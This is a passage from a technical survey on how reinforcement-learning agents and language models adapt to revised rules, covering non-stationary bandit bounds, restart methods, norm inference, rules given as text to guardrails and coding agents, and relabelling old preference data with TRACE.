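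A detector can miss slow drift entirely. If A's probability falls by 0.001 per step, it goes from 0.9 to 0.1 in 800 steps. When the detector compares each block with the one before it, the average difference is 0.02, while chance produces differences of 0.1 or more. Comparing each block with a much older one would reveal the drift, so a designer who doesn't know how fast the rules will change needs comparisons over several time spans.

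Agents can also detect rule changes by monitoring statistics other than the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, 2024) presents detectors that monitor a neural network agent's joint distribution of states and actions, its behaviour, or the uncertainty of its estimates. One detector tests whether the distribution of behaviour has shifted and, if so, pushes the policy away from its previous optimum without erasing it. In Liu's experiments, detection quality affected the reward, which stabilised once the detection window reached a certain size.

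### How much loss is unavoidable

Theorists compare these methods by their dynamic regret. If $r_t(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ at step $t$ and $a_t^*$ is the best action at that step, the dynamic regret over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ r_t(a_t^*) - r_t(a_t) \right]$$

Ordinary regret, the usual measure in a fixed environment, compares the agent with the best single action over the whole period, so it may not show a failure to adapt. Suppose the swap comes halfway through 10,000 steps and the agent takes A throughout. Its ordinary regret is zero because no single action would have earned more, but its dynamic regret is 4,000.

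The variation budget measures how much the rules change:

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a \left| r_{t+1}(a) - r_t(a) \right|$$

The swap uses 0.8 of the budget, whether it happens in one step or over 800. Because the formula takes the largest change at each step, it does not measure how many cases a revision affects. In problems with states, the maximum is taken over all states and actions. Shortening the return period in the shop example could therefore use as much of the budget as reversing every rule in the shop. Loss bounds based on $B$ may be too pessimistic for narrow revisions.

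These definitions lead to a rule for choosing a window. Each unit of change can mislead the agent for up to $W$ steps, until the old observations have left the window, which costs about $BW$ in total. An average of $W$ noisy observations has an error of about $1/\sqrt{W}$, which costs about $T/\sqrt{W}$ over the whole period. The total loss is therefore roughly

$$L(W) = BW + \frac{T}{\sqrt{W}}$$

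Setting the derivative $B - \tfrac{1}{2} T W^{-3/2}$ to zero gives

$$W = \left(\frac{T}{2B}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad L \approx 1.9\, B^{1/3} T^{2/3}$$

For $T = 10{,}000$ and $B = 1$, the best window is about 292 steps and the loss about 880. With $B = 8$, the window shrinks to about 73 and the loss rises to about 1,750. Eight times as much change only doubles the loss, provided that the designer adjusts the window. The formula omits constants such as the size of the noise, so it shows proportions better than exact values. It also shows what a wrong window costs:

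| Window | Loss if $B = 1$ | Loss if $B = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 73 steps | 1,240 | 1,750 |
| 292 steps | 880 | 2,920 |

Underestimating how much the rules will change adds more loss here than overestimating it. If revisions keep coming at a steady rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the loss per step never falls to zero. With one unit of change every 1,000 steps, the agent loses about 0.19 per step even with the best window.

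Cheung and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Their result concerns linear bandits, in which $d$ numbers describe each action and the average reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights that the agent does not know. Its dynamic regret is at least a constant times

$$d^{2/3} B^{1/3} T^{2/3}$$

The proof uses a hypothetical opponent who divides the period into blocks of $H$ steps and picks new weights for each block. Every weight is $+\sqrt{d/4H}$ or $-\sqrt{d/4H}$. The weights are so small that the agent needs most of a block to learn which are positive, and by then the opponent is about to change them. The agent loses on the order of $d\sqrt{H}$ per block, or $dT/\sqrt{H}$ in total. Shorter blocks would increase the total loss but use more of the variation budget, so $H$ can be no smaller than about $(dT)^{2/3}B^{-2/3}$. Substituting this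 value gives the bound. Real rule-makers rarely time their revisions to do the most damage, so an agent can often lose less than the bound.

The same paper claimed that a sliding window matches the bound apart from logarithmic factors, but the proof contained an error. Touati and Vincent published counterexamples and a correction, and they credit Peng Zhao with finding the error first. Three later papers had repeated the argument, which relies on a window's estimate being no further from the current weights than the total change within the window. This holds when each action has its own estimate, as A and B do. But when actions share features, fitting old and new data together can put the estimate further away than that.

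In the corrected analysis, the error from outdated data is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{W}$, ignoring $d$, so the guaranteed limit on loss grows as $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $B = 1$, the best window falls from 292 to about 58 steps and the limit doubles. Cheung and colleagues later revised their paper to assume orthogonal actions, which restores the original rate. The correction weakens the guarantee but doesn't show that windows perform badly. Touati and Vincent left open whether forgetting methods can reach the lower bound in general. They report that Wei and Luo reached it in 2021 by detecting changes with several copies of an ordinary learner, run for different lengths of time on a randomised schedule.

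### What changes when actions have consequences

In a full Markov decision process, an action affects the next state as well as the reward, so a revision can change the dynamics too. A shorter return period, for instance, may change which customers come to the counter. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) therefore uses two variation budgets. $B_r$ is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any average reward. $B_p$ does the same for transition probabilities, measuring each change by the sum of the absolute differences.

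They also found that a sliding window can fail in a way that has no counterpart in bandit problems. The agent estimates transitions from data that may span several versions of the environment, and the combined estimates can describe an environment that never existed, where getting from one state to another may seem almost impossible. Theorists measure this difficulty by the diameter, the expected number of steps the best policy needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. Even if the diameter is small in every real version, the estimated diameter can grow in proportion to $W$, and the agent then plans badly.

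Cheung and colleagues solve this with confidence widening. The agent considers every model of the environment that is compatible with its data, plus an extra margin, and plans for the most favourable one. The extra margin is meant to keep the diameter of that model under control. If $D$ is the largest real diameter, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the average number of actions per state, their bound on the dynamic regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

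$$D\,(B_r + B_p)^{1/4} S^{2/3} A^{1/2} T^{3/4}$$

RestartQ-UCB learns the Q-values directly instead of estimating transitions. For episodes of $H$ steps and a combined budget $\Delta$, Mao and colleagues prove an upper bound of $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}HT^{2/3}$, again up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound for any algorithm is the same except with $H^{2/3}$ instead of $H$, so for five-step episodes the two differ by a factor of 1.7, apart from constants and logarithms. Both bounds grow with the number of states because the agent must recheck each one after a change, and they triple with 27 times as many states. In simulations, RestartQ-UCB earned rewards competitive with those of a leading alternative while using 0.18% of its computing time.

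### When nobody knows the budget

The formulas for the best window, discount or restart period all require the variation budget $B$, but designers seldom know in advance how much the rules will change. One option is to choose the window as if $B$ were 1, but Cheung and colleagues note that the guarantee for such a window becomes meaningless once $B$ reaches about $T^{1/3}$, or roughly 22 for 10,000 steps.

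The Bandit-over-Bandit method learns the window length as well. It divides the period into blocks and runs a fresh sliding-window learner in each. A second learner chooses the window length for each block and receives the block's total reward as its own. Over time, it more often chooses window lengths that have earned more. Its rewards can also change, so it uses an algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent chooses.

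Touati and Vincent apply the same idea to discount factors. Each candidate discounts old data twice as fast as the one before, so a few candidates cover the useful range. For 10,000 episodes, their formulas give seven candidates, which the second learner tries in 100 blocks of 100 episodes. The method achieves the same $T^{3/4}$ rate as their algorithm with a known budget.

Mao and colleagues also give a version of RestartQ-UCB that learns the budget by restarting at two levels. Not knowing the budget adds a term of about $H^{3/4}T^{3/4}$ to its bound, and this term can dominate when the rules change little. Wei and Luo's detection method keeps the $T^{2/3}$ rate without knowing the budget. Mao and colleagues object that it is complicated and needs a lot of memory, because it maintains many copies of the learner and constantly switches among them.

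Detection can also depend on the agent's goal. Ding and colleagues studied agents that seek or avoid risk instead of maximising the average reward. If the designer knows the budget, meaning the limit on how much the rules can change in total, they can handle risk and forgetting separately. Otherwise, the detector has to take the agent's attitude to risk into account.

### Restarting less and keeping more

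RestartQ-UCB has strong guarantees but wastes much of what the agent has learned. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) attribute this to restarts that erase everything and follow a timetable even if nothing has changed. They propose three alternatives.

A partial restart raises each Q-value only as far as the budget requires. If $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_p$ are the budgets for rewards and transitions, an optimal Q-value can change by at most $\Delta_r$ plus half of $\Delta_p$ times the largest optimal Q-value at any later step. Suppose this bound is 0.6 and the agent has learned a value of 0.3 in a five-step episode with rewards of up to 1 per step. A partial restart sets the value to 0.9, whereas a full restart would set it to 5, so the agent needs much less experience after a partial restart to relearn that the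 action is poor.

An adaptive restart happens only when relearning seems worthwhile. The agent first measures how many episodes it needs to learn, and uses this number as the length of a window. It records the reward $r_L$ that it earned in the first window, while it was still learning, the best reward $r_B$ in any window so far, and the current reward $r_C$. If $n$ windows remain, it restarts when

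$$r_C\, n < r_L + r_B (n-1)$$

Suppose $r_L = 20$, $r_B = 90$ and $r_C = 80$. With ten windows left, carrying on would earn 800 and restarting would earn 830, so the agent restarts. With five left, carrying on would earn 400 and restarting 380, so the agent keeps its outdated policy.

A selective restart changes only some of the Q-values. When the value of a state and action shifts, the agent traces back the steps that led there and adjusts the values along that path. This method comes closest to handling changed and unchanged cases separately. Nonaka and colleagues combined selective restarts with RandomizedQ, a faster learning algorithm designed for fixed environments.

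They tested the methods in two small environments, with five runs of each trial. One was a randomly generated problem with five states and five actions. The other, a "combination lock", rewards the agent so rarely that exploration is difficult. Its abrupt version changes every 1,001 episodes. Partial and adaptive restarts together cut the dynamic regret of RestartQ-UCB by 74% in the random environment and by 45% in the abrupt combination lock, where selective restarts cut it by 91%. RestartQ-UCB did badly largely because it restarted very often, usually when the agent could still have earned the maximum reward without restarting.

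The experiments did not test RandomizedQ without selective restarts, so part of the 91% figure may come from the faster learner. After several thousand episodes, the method also began to drift away from the best policy. The designer must know the budget to use partial restarts, and setting it very high to be safe makes them almost full restarts.

Adaptive restarts fail when only B changes. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a change that leaves the agent's reward as high as before. An agent that relies on it will therefore miss newly permitted options. They recommend adding occasional scheduled restarts, which force the agent to try everything again.

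### Inferring the rule from other agents

An agent can also learn about rules by watching others. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that treat norms as explicit hypotheses and revise their confidence in each one as they observe behaviour. In their simulated world, agents collect apples, own territory and clean a river whose pollution slows apple growth. A prohibition might forbid an agent to enter a cell with apples on someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger and a deadline. For example, a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps when it is more than 30% polluted.

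The learner starts with 68 candidate norms, each of which it considers improbable. It assumes that the other agents pursue their own interests but follow a shared set of norms. For each candidate norm $\nu$, it works out by planning how attractive each action would be to an agent that obeys the norm. More attractive actions are more likely, so this gives the probability of the action it actually observes. It then applies Bayes' rule:

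$$P(\nu \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \nu)\, P(\nu)$$

Suppose an agent is three times as likely to detour around apples on a neighbour's land if the norm exists. Each detour a learner sees then triples the odds that the norm exists. A learner that starts by giving the norm a 5% probability needs to see six detours to pass 95%, the paper's threshold for counting a norm as learned.

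In the main experiment, the learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps, with 13 runs per condition. It learned most of the norms in that time, while methods that learn from rewards without a model of the environment reportedly need millions of steps. One exception was a farmer's obligation to pay a cleaner, for which the learner's confidence reached only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay him and often failed, and the learner took these failures as evidence against the norm.

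By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were real. Some of the false norms were variants of the same rule with different thresholds. Others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was that dirty and concluded that moving then was forbidden. An agent like this could keep obeying a ban that has been lifted if everyone else still avoids the action out of habit.

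Explicit hypotheses should nevertheless make it easier to abandon an old rule. In the swap example, suppose an agent gives the old rule odds of 99 to 1 over the new one. A failure of A is nine times as likely under the new rule, so three failures in a row shift the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour of the new rule. A's failures also count as evidence for B, even though the agent hasn't tried B since the swap. An agent that learns a separate habit for each action would have to test B. In the shop, a clerk who knows that the rule has the form "accept returns for $k$ days" can infer from one reliable objection on day 20 that he should also refuse returns on day 25.

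This speed depends on the agent allowing for change. If it assumes the rule is fixed, its confidence grows with every observation, and after 1,000 steps under the old rule it needs about 1,000 under the new one to adapt, just like the agent that averages everything. If it instead assumes a 1% chance of a swap at every step, the odds it gives any rule can't exceed 99 to 1 before each new observation. The new rule must also be among the hypotheses the agent considers. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model that sees a familiar rule fail behaves more like a fast or a slow learner.

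Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's update rule does not account for changes in norms, and their experiments never change a norm that agents are already following. Their agents mainly learn existing norms, so the experiments show how fast agents can acquire rules but not how fast they can give them up.

In their closest experiment to this, some norms disappeared without being revised. Six agents had limited lifespans, and newcomers who knew none of the norms replaced them one by one. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations did not survive reliably even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, so newcomers had few examples to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and they sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through, which left others with even less evidence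 that it existed.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could use a written text to set an agent's starting probabilities for norms. An agent that has read the new rule would then need fewer observations to adopt it.

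## Giving the agent the current rules as text

A developer can train a language model once to apply whatever rules appear in its input, and then change the rules by editing the text.

An edit to the rules text can take effect at the next request, so the adaptation lag can be close to zero. If the new rule is a mistake, the developer can restore the old one without losing anything else the model has learned since. Dated copies of the text show which rules were in force when the model gave a particular answer.

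All this depends on the text reaching the model, and on the model understanding it and following it even where training favours something else. A simplified formula shows why habits matter. Let $b$ be the log-odds that the model does what a rule requires when it can't see the rule, and let $k$ be the amount that reading the rule adds. The probability of compliance is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b+k)}}$$

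With $b = -3$ and $k = 4$, the rule raises compliance from 5% to 73%. If the contrary habit is stronger, with $b = -6$, the same rule raises compliance only from 0.2% to 12%.

### Rules the model has and hasn't trained on

Many companies use a guardrail, a second model that checks users' queries and the main model's responses. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail, BabelGuard-7B, that takes its rules as input at run time. They extracted prohibitions from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI, then used language models to generate queries and responses that break or respect each rule, in 13 language settings. Given one or more rules and a text to check, BabelGuard-7B judges whether the text is safe, lists any rules the text violates and gives a reason.

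To simulate an update, the researchers withheld a random 10% of the rules from the first stage of training. In the second stage they trained the model on these rules, mixed with about five examples for each old rule. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses violations or raises false alarms. For both old and new rules, the model scored 0.97 on simple queries and 0.90 on queries that hide the violation in professional language. On chatbot responses it scored 0.66 for the old rules and 0.67 for the new ones.

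These scores show that the model learned the new rules about as well as the old ones, but not that it can apply a rule just by reading it, because the second stage trained it on the new rules. Measuring any loss of performance on the old rules would also require the scores for those rules from before the second stage.

Zhao and colleagues tested reading more directly by using the model from the end of the first stage, which had never trained on the withheld rules. The table compares its F1 scores with those of the fully trained model.

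| Rules tested | Rule in the input? | Simple queries | Disguised queries | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld from training | No | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Withheld from training | Yes | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| All rules, after full training | No | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| All rules, after full training | Yes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Giving the model the text of a withheld rule raised its average score from 0.61 to 0.75. The fully trained model averaged 0.84 with the text, so the text alone closed roughly three fifths of the gap, although the two models were tested on different cases. On simple queries, the text also helped the first model find more violations while reducing its false alarms from 16% to 9%.

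The test is easier than many real revisions. Every rule forbids something, and the model already recognised many violations without seeing the rule. None of the rules permits what the model had learned to reject, so the results give little evidence about how it handles relaxed rules. The labels for the hardest cases are also uncertain, since individual human annotators agreed with the labels on responses only 73% of the time.

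### Rule sets the model can't have memorised

For the main comparison, BabelGuard received only the rule that mattered. Real rule sets also contain exceptions, conditions and rules that don't apply, and a revision may introduce unfamiliar concepts. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested these difficulties at three levels in *SafePyramid*. They used language models to generate 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in ten domains, such as privacy and fraud, with three rule sets for each. The model under test has to list exactly the rules that the conversation violates.

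- L0 has 16 rules on average, which the model can check one by one. About half are distractors, which concern the same topic but don't apply to what happened.
- L1 adds exceptions and conditions, for an average of 29 rules. In one example, a base rule requires the chatbot to say that its guidance isn't legal advice. An exception waives this for a user under deadline pressure, but then requires the chatbot to tell him to stop compiling data until he has legal clearance.
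- L2 keeps the same kinds of rules but rewrites them in an invented framework with its own concepts and terms, for an average of 33 rules. The model has to learn the framework from the text.

The table gives the share of cases in which selected models found the exact set of violated rules. The first four are general models, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is a specialised guardrail that accepts custom rules.

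| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Exact match is a strict measure, because one wrong verdict among 33 rules makes the whole case count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report how far the predicted and true sets differ. If false alarms and misses were equally common, their figures imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 3.7% of individual rules at L0, 3.6% at L1 and 7.5% at L2. Its lower score at L1 therefore comes mostly from longer lists, while the invented framework at L2 doubled its error rate. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives error rates of 3.4% at L0 and 5.1% at L1, so the exceptions and conditions at L1 did make it misjudge more rules.

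Many errors at L0 came from matching keywords. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot endorsed a claim it had only quoted or denied. At L1, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, and overlooked context that ruled the exception out.

Dividing up the task helped with long lists. When GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted for it, its exact-match score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% at L1 but reached only 8.0% at L2. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most at L2, where its score on a more lenient matching measure was 14.5 points higher at the highest effort setting than at the lowest.

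L2 is harder than most revisions because it uses invented terms, while most revisions keep most of the old vocabulary. It is easier in another way, because a model has no learned habits for invented terms. The benchmark tests whether a model can understand new rules, but not whether it will give up an old norm for them.

### What changes when someone edits the text

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, compared models' behaviour before and after real edits to Skills, instruction files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. From the histories of 3,159 Skills, they collected lines that added or deleted a rule naming a command, file path or identifier. A language model then wrote requests that needed the rule without mentioning it. The researchers gave each request to the models with the old or the new version of the file, and checked whether the answers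 contained the required text.

In one case, the new version of a note-organising Skill included an instruction to read an index file. None of 80 answers named this file with the old version, but 43 did with the new one. Across 16 open-weight models, adding a rule raised compliance by an average of 41 percentage points. Qwen 3.5-27B's compliance, for example, rose from 28% to 71%. Five closed models gained similar amounts on a smaller set of requests, and newer generations of models didn't gain detectably more than older ones.

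Much of this gain came from information the model had lacked. When the old file didn't mention the command or path, compliance rose by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model. When the old file already mentioned it, the average gain was 8 points, partly because compliance was already high. A control experiment also found that stating the rule raised compliance by 15 points more than a sentence that only named the command or path. The study therefore shows that text is good at supplying facts a model can't guess, but offers less evidence about rules that contradict a habit.

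The new rules also affected some requests that didn't need them. On 260 such requests, six models used the rule's command or path 2 to 6 percentage points more often after the edit.

Longer inputs weakened the effect. Wang and colleagues placed the same requests inside simulated coding sessions, with a system prompt, tool descriptions and an earlier exchange. Roughly three fifths of the original gain remained at about 15,000 tokens (word fragments), and roughly two fifths at 40,000. A rule that works well in a short test can therefore be much less effective late in a long session.

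Another test used four agents that could run commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project. The edit made these agents 16 to 36 points more likely to take the required action. Coding tools usually show an agent only a Skill's name and description until it decides to open the file. With this setup, the agents kept 51% of the gain on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept all of it, while the three open models kept about 38%.

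### Why deleting a rule is different

Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points across eight models, about three quarters as much as adding a rule raised it. The effect depended on why the maintainer had deleted the rule. Compliance fell by only 12 points when another copy remained in the file, but by 58 when a new rule replaced the old one. These last two figures are rough because they come from 27 and 24 rules, respectively. One possible explanation is that a replacement gives the model something to do instead, which a plain deletion does not.

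Deleting the rule removes $k$ from the formula above, so the model falls back on its trained default, $b$. With $b = -3$ and $k = 4$, compliance falls from 73% to 5%. But if the developer has also trained the model on the rule, so that $b = 3$, compliance falls only from 99.9% to 95%. Replacing the rule with its opposite, so that $k = -4$, would lower compliance with the old rule to 27%.

Deleting a rule's text from the input removes some behaviours but not others. A model is unlikely to have learned the path of one project's index file in training, so the behaviour mostly disappears with the rule. BabelGuard, however, was trained on its rules, and it still scored 0.95 on simple queries without their text, compared with 0.97 with it. Deleting one of these rules from its input leaves most of the behaviour in place because the behaviour is also stored in the weights.

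The default can also be something nobody intended. Suppose a shop's chatbot is given the rule "Accept returns for 14 days", and the owner deletes it because she wants the earlier 30-day period back. The chatbot has no 30-day rule to fall back on, so it may accept a return on day 200 if training made it obliging, or refuse one on day 5 if training made it cautious. The owner should instead write "Accept returns for 30 days". For the same reason, when lifting a ban, it is better to state what is now allowed than just to delete the ban.

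### Rules that a program applies

When a language model interprets the rules, the same case can get different verdicts, and contradictory rules can go unnoticed. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to apply formal rules, which the system revises from feedback. The system allows or refuses the actions of an agent that can use tools. A language model first converts each action into a record with fields such as the data, the recipient and the authorisation. A rule might forbid sending confidential data to an external recipient. The same record always gets the same decision, although the language model can fill in the fields incorrectly.

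VEPA receives feedback on its decisions at set intervals and separates the cases its current rules got wrong from those they got right. A language model then proposes edits, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A checker rejects any version in which two rules could give opposite decisions on the same event.

VEPA scores the remaining versions on adaptation and regression separately. Adaptation is how well a version repairs the failures in $F_t$. For a set of rules $\rho$, the regressions are the cases it breaks:

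$$\mathrm{Reg}(\rho) = \{(e, y) \in C_t : G_\rho(e) \neq y\}$$

Here $e$ is an event, $y$ is the right decision and $G_\rho(e)$ is the decision the rules give. Suppose version A repairs eight failures and breaks five correct decisions, version B repairs six and breaks none, and version C repairs five and breaks two. VEPA drops C because B is better on both counts. It keeps both A and B as candidates because choosing between them requires deciding how many broken decisions to accept for each repair.

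The system lets a new rule affect decisions only after enough evidence supports it, and stops using the rule if later feedback contradicts it. This reduces the harm from evaluator errors but makes the system slower to follow a real rule change.

VEPA achieved a higher F1 on three benchmarks of agent safety and security than guardrails that rely on language models, including some that learn by accumulating written notes. Nguyen and colleagues report that the advantage persisted when they corrupted some of the feedback. The comparison covers only events to which VEPA's active rules apply. The formal rules don't decide other events, so here too, deleting a rule leaves the outcome to a default.

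The definition of regression assumes that decisions that were right are still right. This is reasonable when feedback fills gaps in an incomplete set of rules. After the rules are revised, however, $C_t$ may still contain old labels for cases whose correct decision has changed, and VEPA would then count a correct new decision as a regression. The developer would have to remove or relabel those cases first. The same problem arises with old preference data.

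### When nobody has written the norm down

An agent that joins a workplace or an online community may have to work out the norms there from how the members behave. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) call this ability normative competence. They tested it with 48 arbitrary norms that a model is unlikely to have learned in training, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "drendal" in place of "and".

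In the experiment, a newcomer and two established agents, all language models, discuss difficult exam questions. The established agents know and follow the norm. If the newcomer's message breaks it, they answer "No response." and don't share their reasoning, which would have helped the newcomer answer correctly. They never explain what the newcomer did wrong. Over 50 questions with three rounds each, the newcomer mostly watches at first and then takes part more and more.

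A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on a frontier model. The researchers then added a component that edits the newcomer's messages to fit the community. They tried several designs, including one that copies the style of the transcripts directly, one that first writes down the norm it has inferred, and one that compares accepted messages with rejected ones.

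These components helped unevenly. Direct copying worked best, averaging 61% compliance. Across designs, compliance averaged 61% for norms that required inserting a symbol or phrase and 17% for norms that required an exact count. Small differences in wording could matter as much as the type of norm. One model using direct copying followed a rule to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the equivalent rule for "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

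The components also over-imitated. Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits that the community did not enforce, and the newcomer copied these along with the norm. In one community the only norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the component inferred that every response must also contain a star and the words "side" and "velmish". Components that followed the norm better also tended to copy more of the habits. Designs that used rejections copied somewhat less, but didn't solve the problem.

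The researchers then made imitation a disadvantage by limiting responses to 200 words and giving the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A selective newcomer would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, but accuracy and compliance fell in almost every condition. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. Preschool children, however, copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The lower scores are indirect evidence of over-imitation, because sonnets in the transcripts could also have lowered them by making the norm harder to spot.

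The community's norm never changed in these experiments, so they don't measure how newcomers adapt to a changed norm. Over-imitation would probably make adapting harder, because a newcomer could mistake other members' leftover habits for a norm still in force, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's rule-learning agents could. If someone has the authority to write the norm down, doing so would remove this ambiguity.

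### Choosing between text and weights

Giving the agent rules as text works well when the rules change often, differ between customers, or depend on facts the model can't have learned in training, such as a file path or this month's return period. It works best when the rules are few, use familiar concepts, and appear in the context shortly before the model has to apply them. Text is also usually the better choice if the developer must be able to reverse a change immediately.

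Training rules into the weights suits stable norms that must hold even when the model doesn't read the text. An agent 40,000 tokens into a session may pay much less attention to a written rule, and one that loads instructions on demand may never open the file containing it. Training also suits small models that can't reliably work through a long list of rules and exceptions.

Reading the rules as text also takes tokens and time on every request. In the Skill study, loading the file increased the tokens an agent used in a session by 50% on average. BabelGuard's smaller version, which has its rules only in its weights, took 0.055 seconds per input. The version that reads rules took 1.46 seconds, but it is also larger and writes out its reasons. If reading the rules costs a tenth of a cent per request and retraining costs $5,000, text is cheaper when the model handles fewer than five million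 requests between rule changes.

The studies are least conclusive about revisions that contradict a strong habit. A developer can test such a revision by running the model on the cases it changes, first without the new rule and then with it. If the model still follows the old rule when given the new one, the text alone is not enough and the developer will have to retrain the model.

A developer can also edit the text immediately and train the model on the new rule later. BabelGuard's second stage shows one way to do this training, with a few examples of each old rule mixed in. But once the model has been trained on a rule, deleting the rule's text no longer removes the behaviour, so it makes sense to train only on rules the developer expects to keep.

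## Reusing training data collected under the old rules

A developer who retrains a model after a revision usually still has the preference pairs from earlier training. Some of the judgements in them are now wrong, but the data doesn't show which. If the developer trains on all the pairs, the model learns the old rule again, but discarding them all would lose the judgements that still hold.

The developer could pay people to judge everything again, but new labels are expensive and can be unreliable. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) points to ambiguous guidelines, drift in how annotators interpret them, and lower consistency in large projects. Some differences between old and new labels would also be unrelated to the rule change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which annotators gave different scores to identical content,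 and classed only one as reflecting a genuine preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch labels that drift.

Converting the old labels can cost less than replacing them. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) advises teams that change their labelling procedure to define how to convert old data to the new standard, and warns that they will otherwise lose much of it. What a developer can convert depends on what she knows about the change. If the rules were revised in writing, she can check each old answer against the new text. If views have changed gradually without a written record, she may have only the date of each judgement to guide her.

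### Sorting old pairs by the new rules

Sen Sharma and colleagues developed a method for written revisions called TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation). A strong language model acts as judge. It reads the new rules and decides whether each answer in a pair complies with them, without comparing the two answers. TRACE then does one of three things:

- If the preferred answer violates the new rules and the rejected one complies, it inverts the preference.
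- If both answers violate the new rules, it suppresses both.
- If the preferred answer complies, it retains the pair.

Suppose a shop's chatbot learned to accept returns for 30 days, and the owner shortens the period to 14. Three old pairs would be sorted as follows.

| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Under the 14-day rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on day 20 | Full refund | No refund, because the period is over | Only the rejected answer complies | Invert |
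| Refund on day 20 | Full refund | Refund minus a 20% fee | Neither complies | Suppress |
| Refund on day 5 | Full refund | No refund | Only the preferred answer complies | Retain |

The second pair shows why a developer can't just swap the labels whenever the preferred answer becomes wrong. A preference records only that one answer was better than the other. The evaluator rejected the refund with a fee because the shop doesn't charge one, and it still doesn't under the revised rules. Swapping the labels would teach the chatbot to charge customers a fee for returns it should refuse. Sen Sharma and colleagues use the term "false dichotomy problem" for the mistaken assumption that one of the two answers must be right.

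The sorting works less well when the new rules are looser. If both answers comply with the new rules, Sen Sharma and colleagues keep the pair because it contains no new preference signal. Suppose the owner later lengthens the return period again and writes that the chatbot "may" accept returns until day 30. In an old pair where the preferred answer is to refuse a return on day 20, that answer still complies, so TRACE keeps the pair and trains the chatbot to keep refusing. When a change only loosens the rules, every answer that complied before still complies, so TRACE finds no conflicts as long as the old preferred answers followed the old rules. If the owner instead writes that the chatbot "must" accept these returns, refusing becomes a violation and TRACE inverts the pair.

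The main example in the 2025 preprint by Sen Sharma and colleagues avoids this problem. Under the old rules, a model refused to advise a user with severe anxiety. After TRACE, it suggested breathing exercises and explained when to seek professional help. The new rules permitted therapeutic material but also required constructive alternatives where possible, so the judge could mark a bare refusal as a violation.

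A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't capture changes of degree. If the owner now wants shorter answers but still allows long ones, a pair with the longer answer marked as better stays unchanged.

### Training on the sorted pairs

TRACE builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. DPO compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy from before retraining, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For two answers $y_+$ and $y_-$ to a prompt $x$, it measures how far training has shifted the balance towards $y_+$:

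$$\Delta(y_+, y_-) = \log\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}$$

For an inverted pair, $y_+$ is the answer that the evaluator originally rejected. The model minimises the loss

$$\ell_{\text{invert}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training starts at $\Delta = 0$, where the loss is 0.69. The example command that accompanies Sen Sharma and colleagues' code sets $\beta = 0.3$. With that value, the loss falls to 0.11 when $\Delta$ reaches 7.3. A model that used to favour the old answer by 99 to 1 would then favour the new one by about 15 to 1.

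When both answers are wrong, TRACE has no better answer to train towards. It lowers the probability of each by minimising

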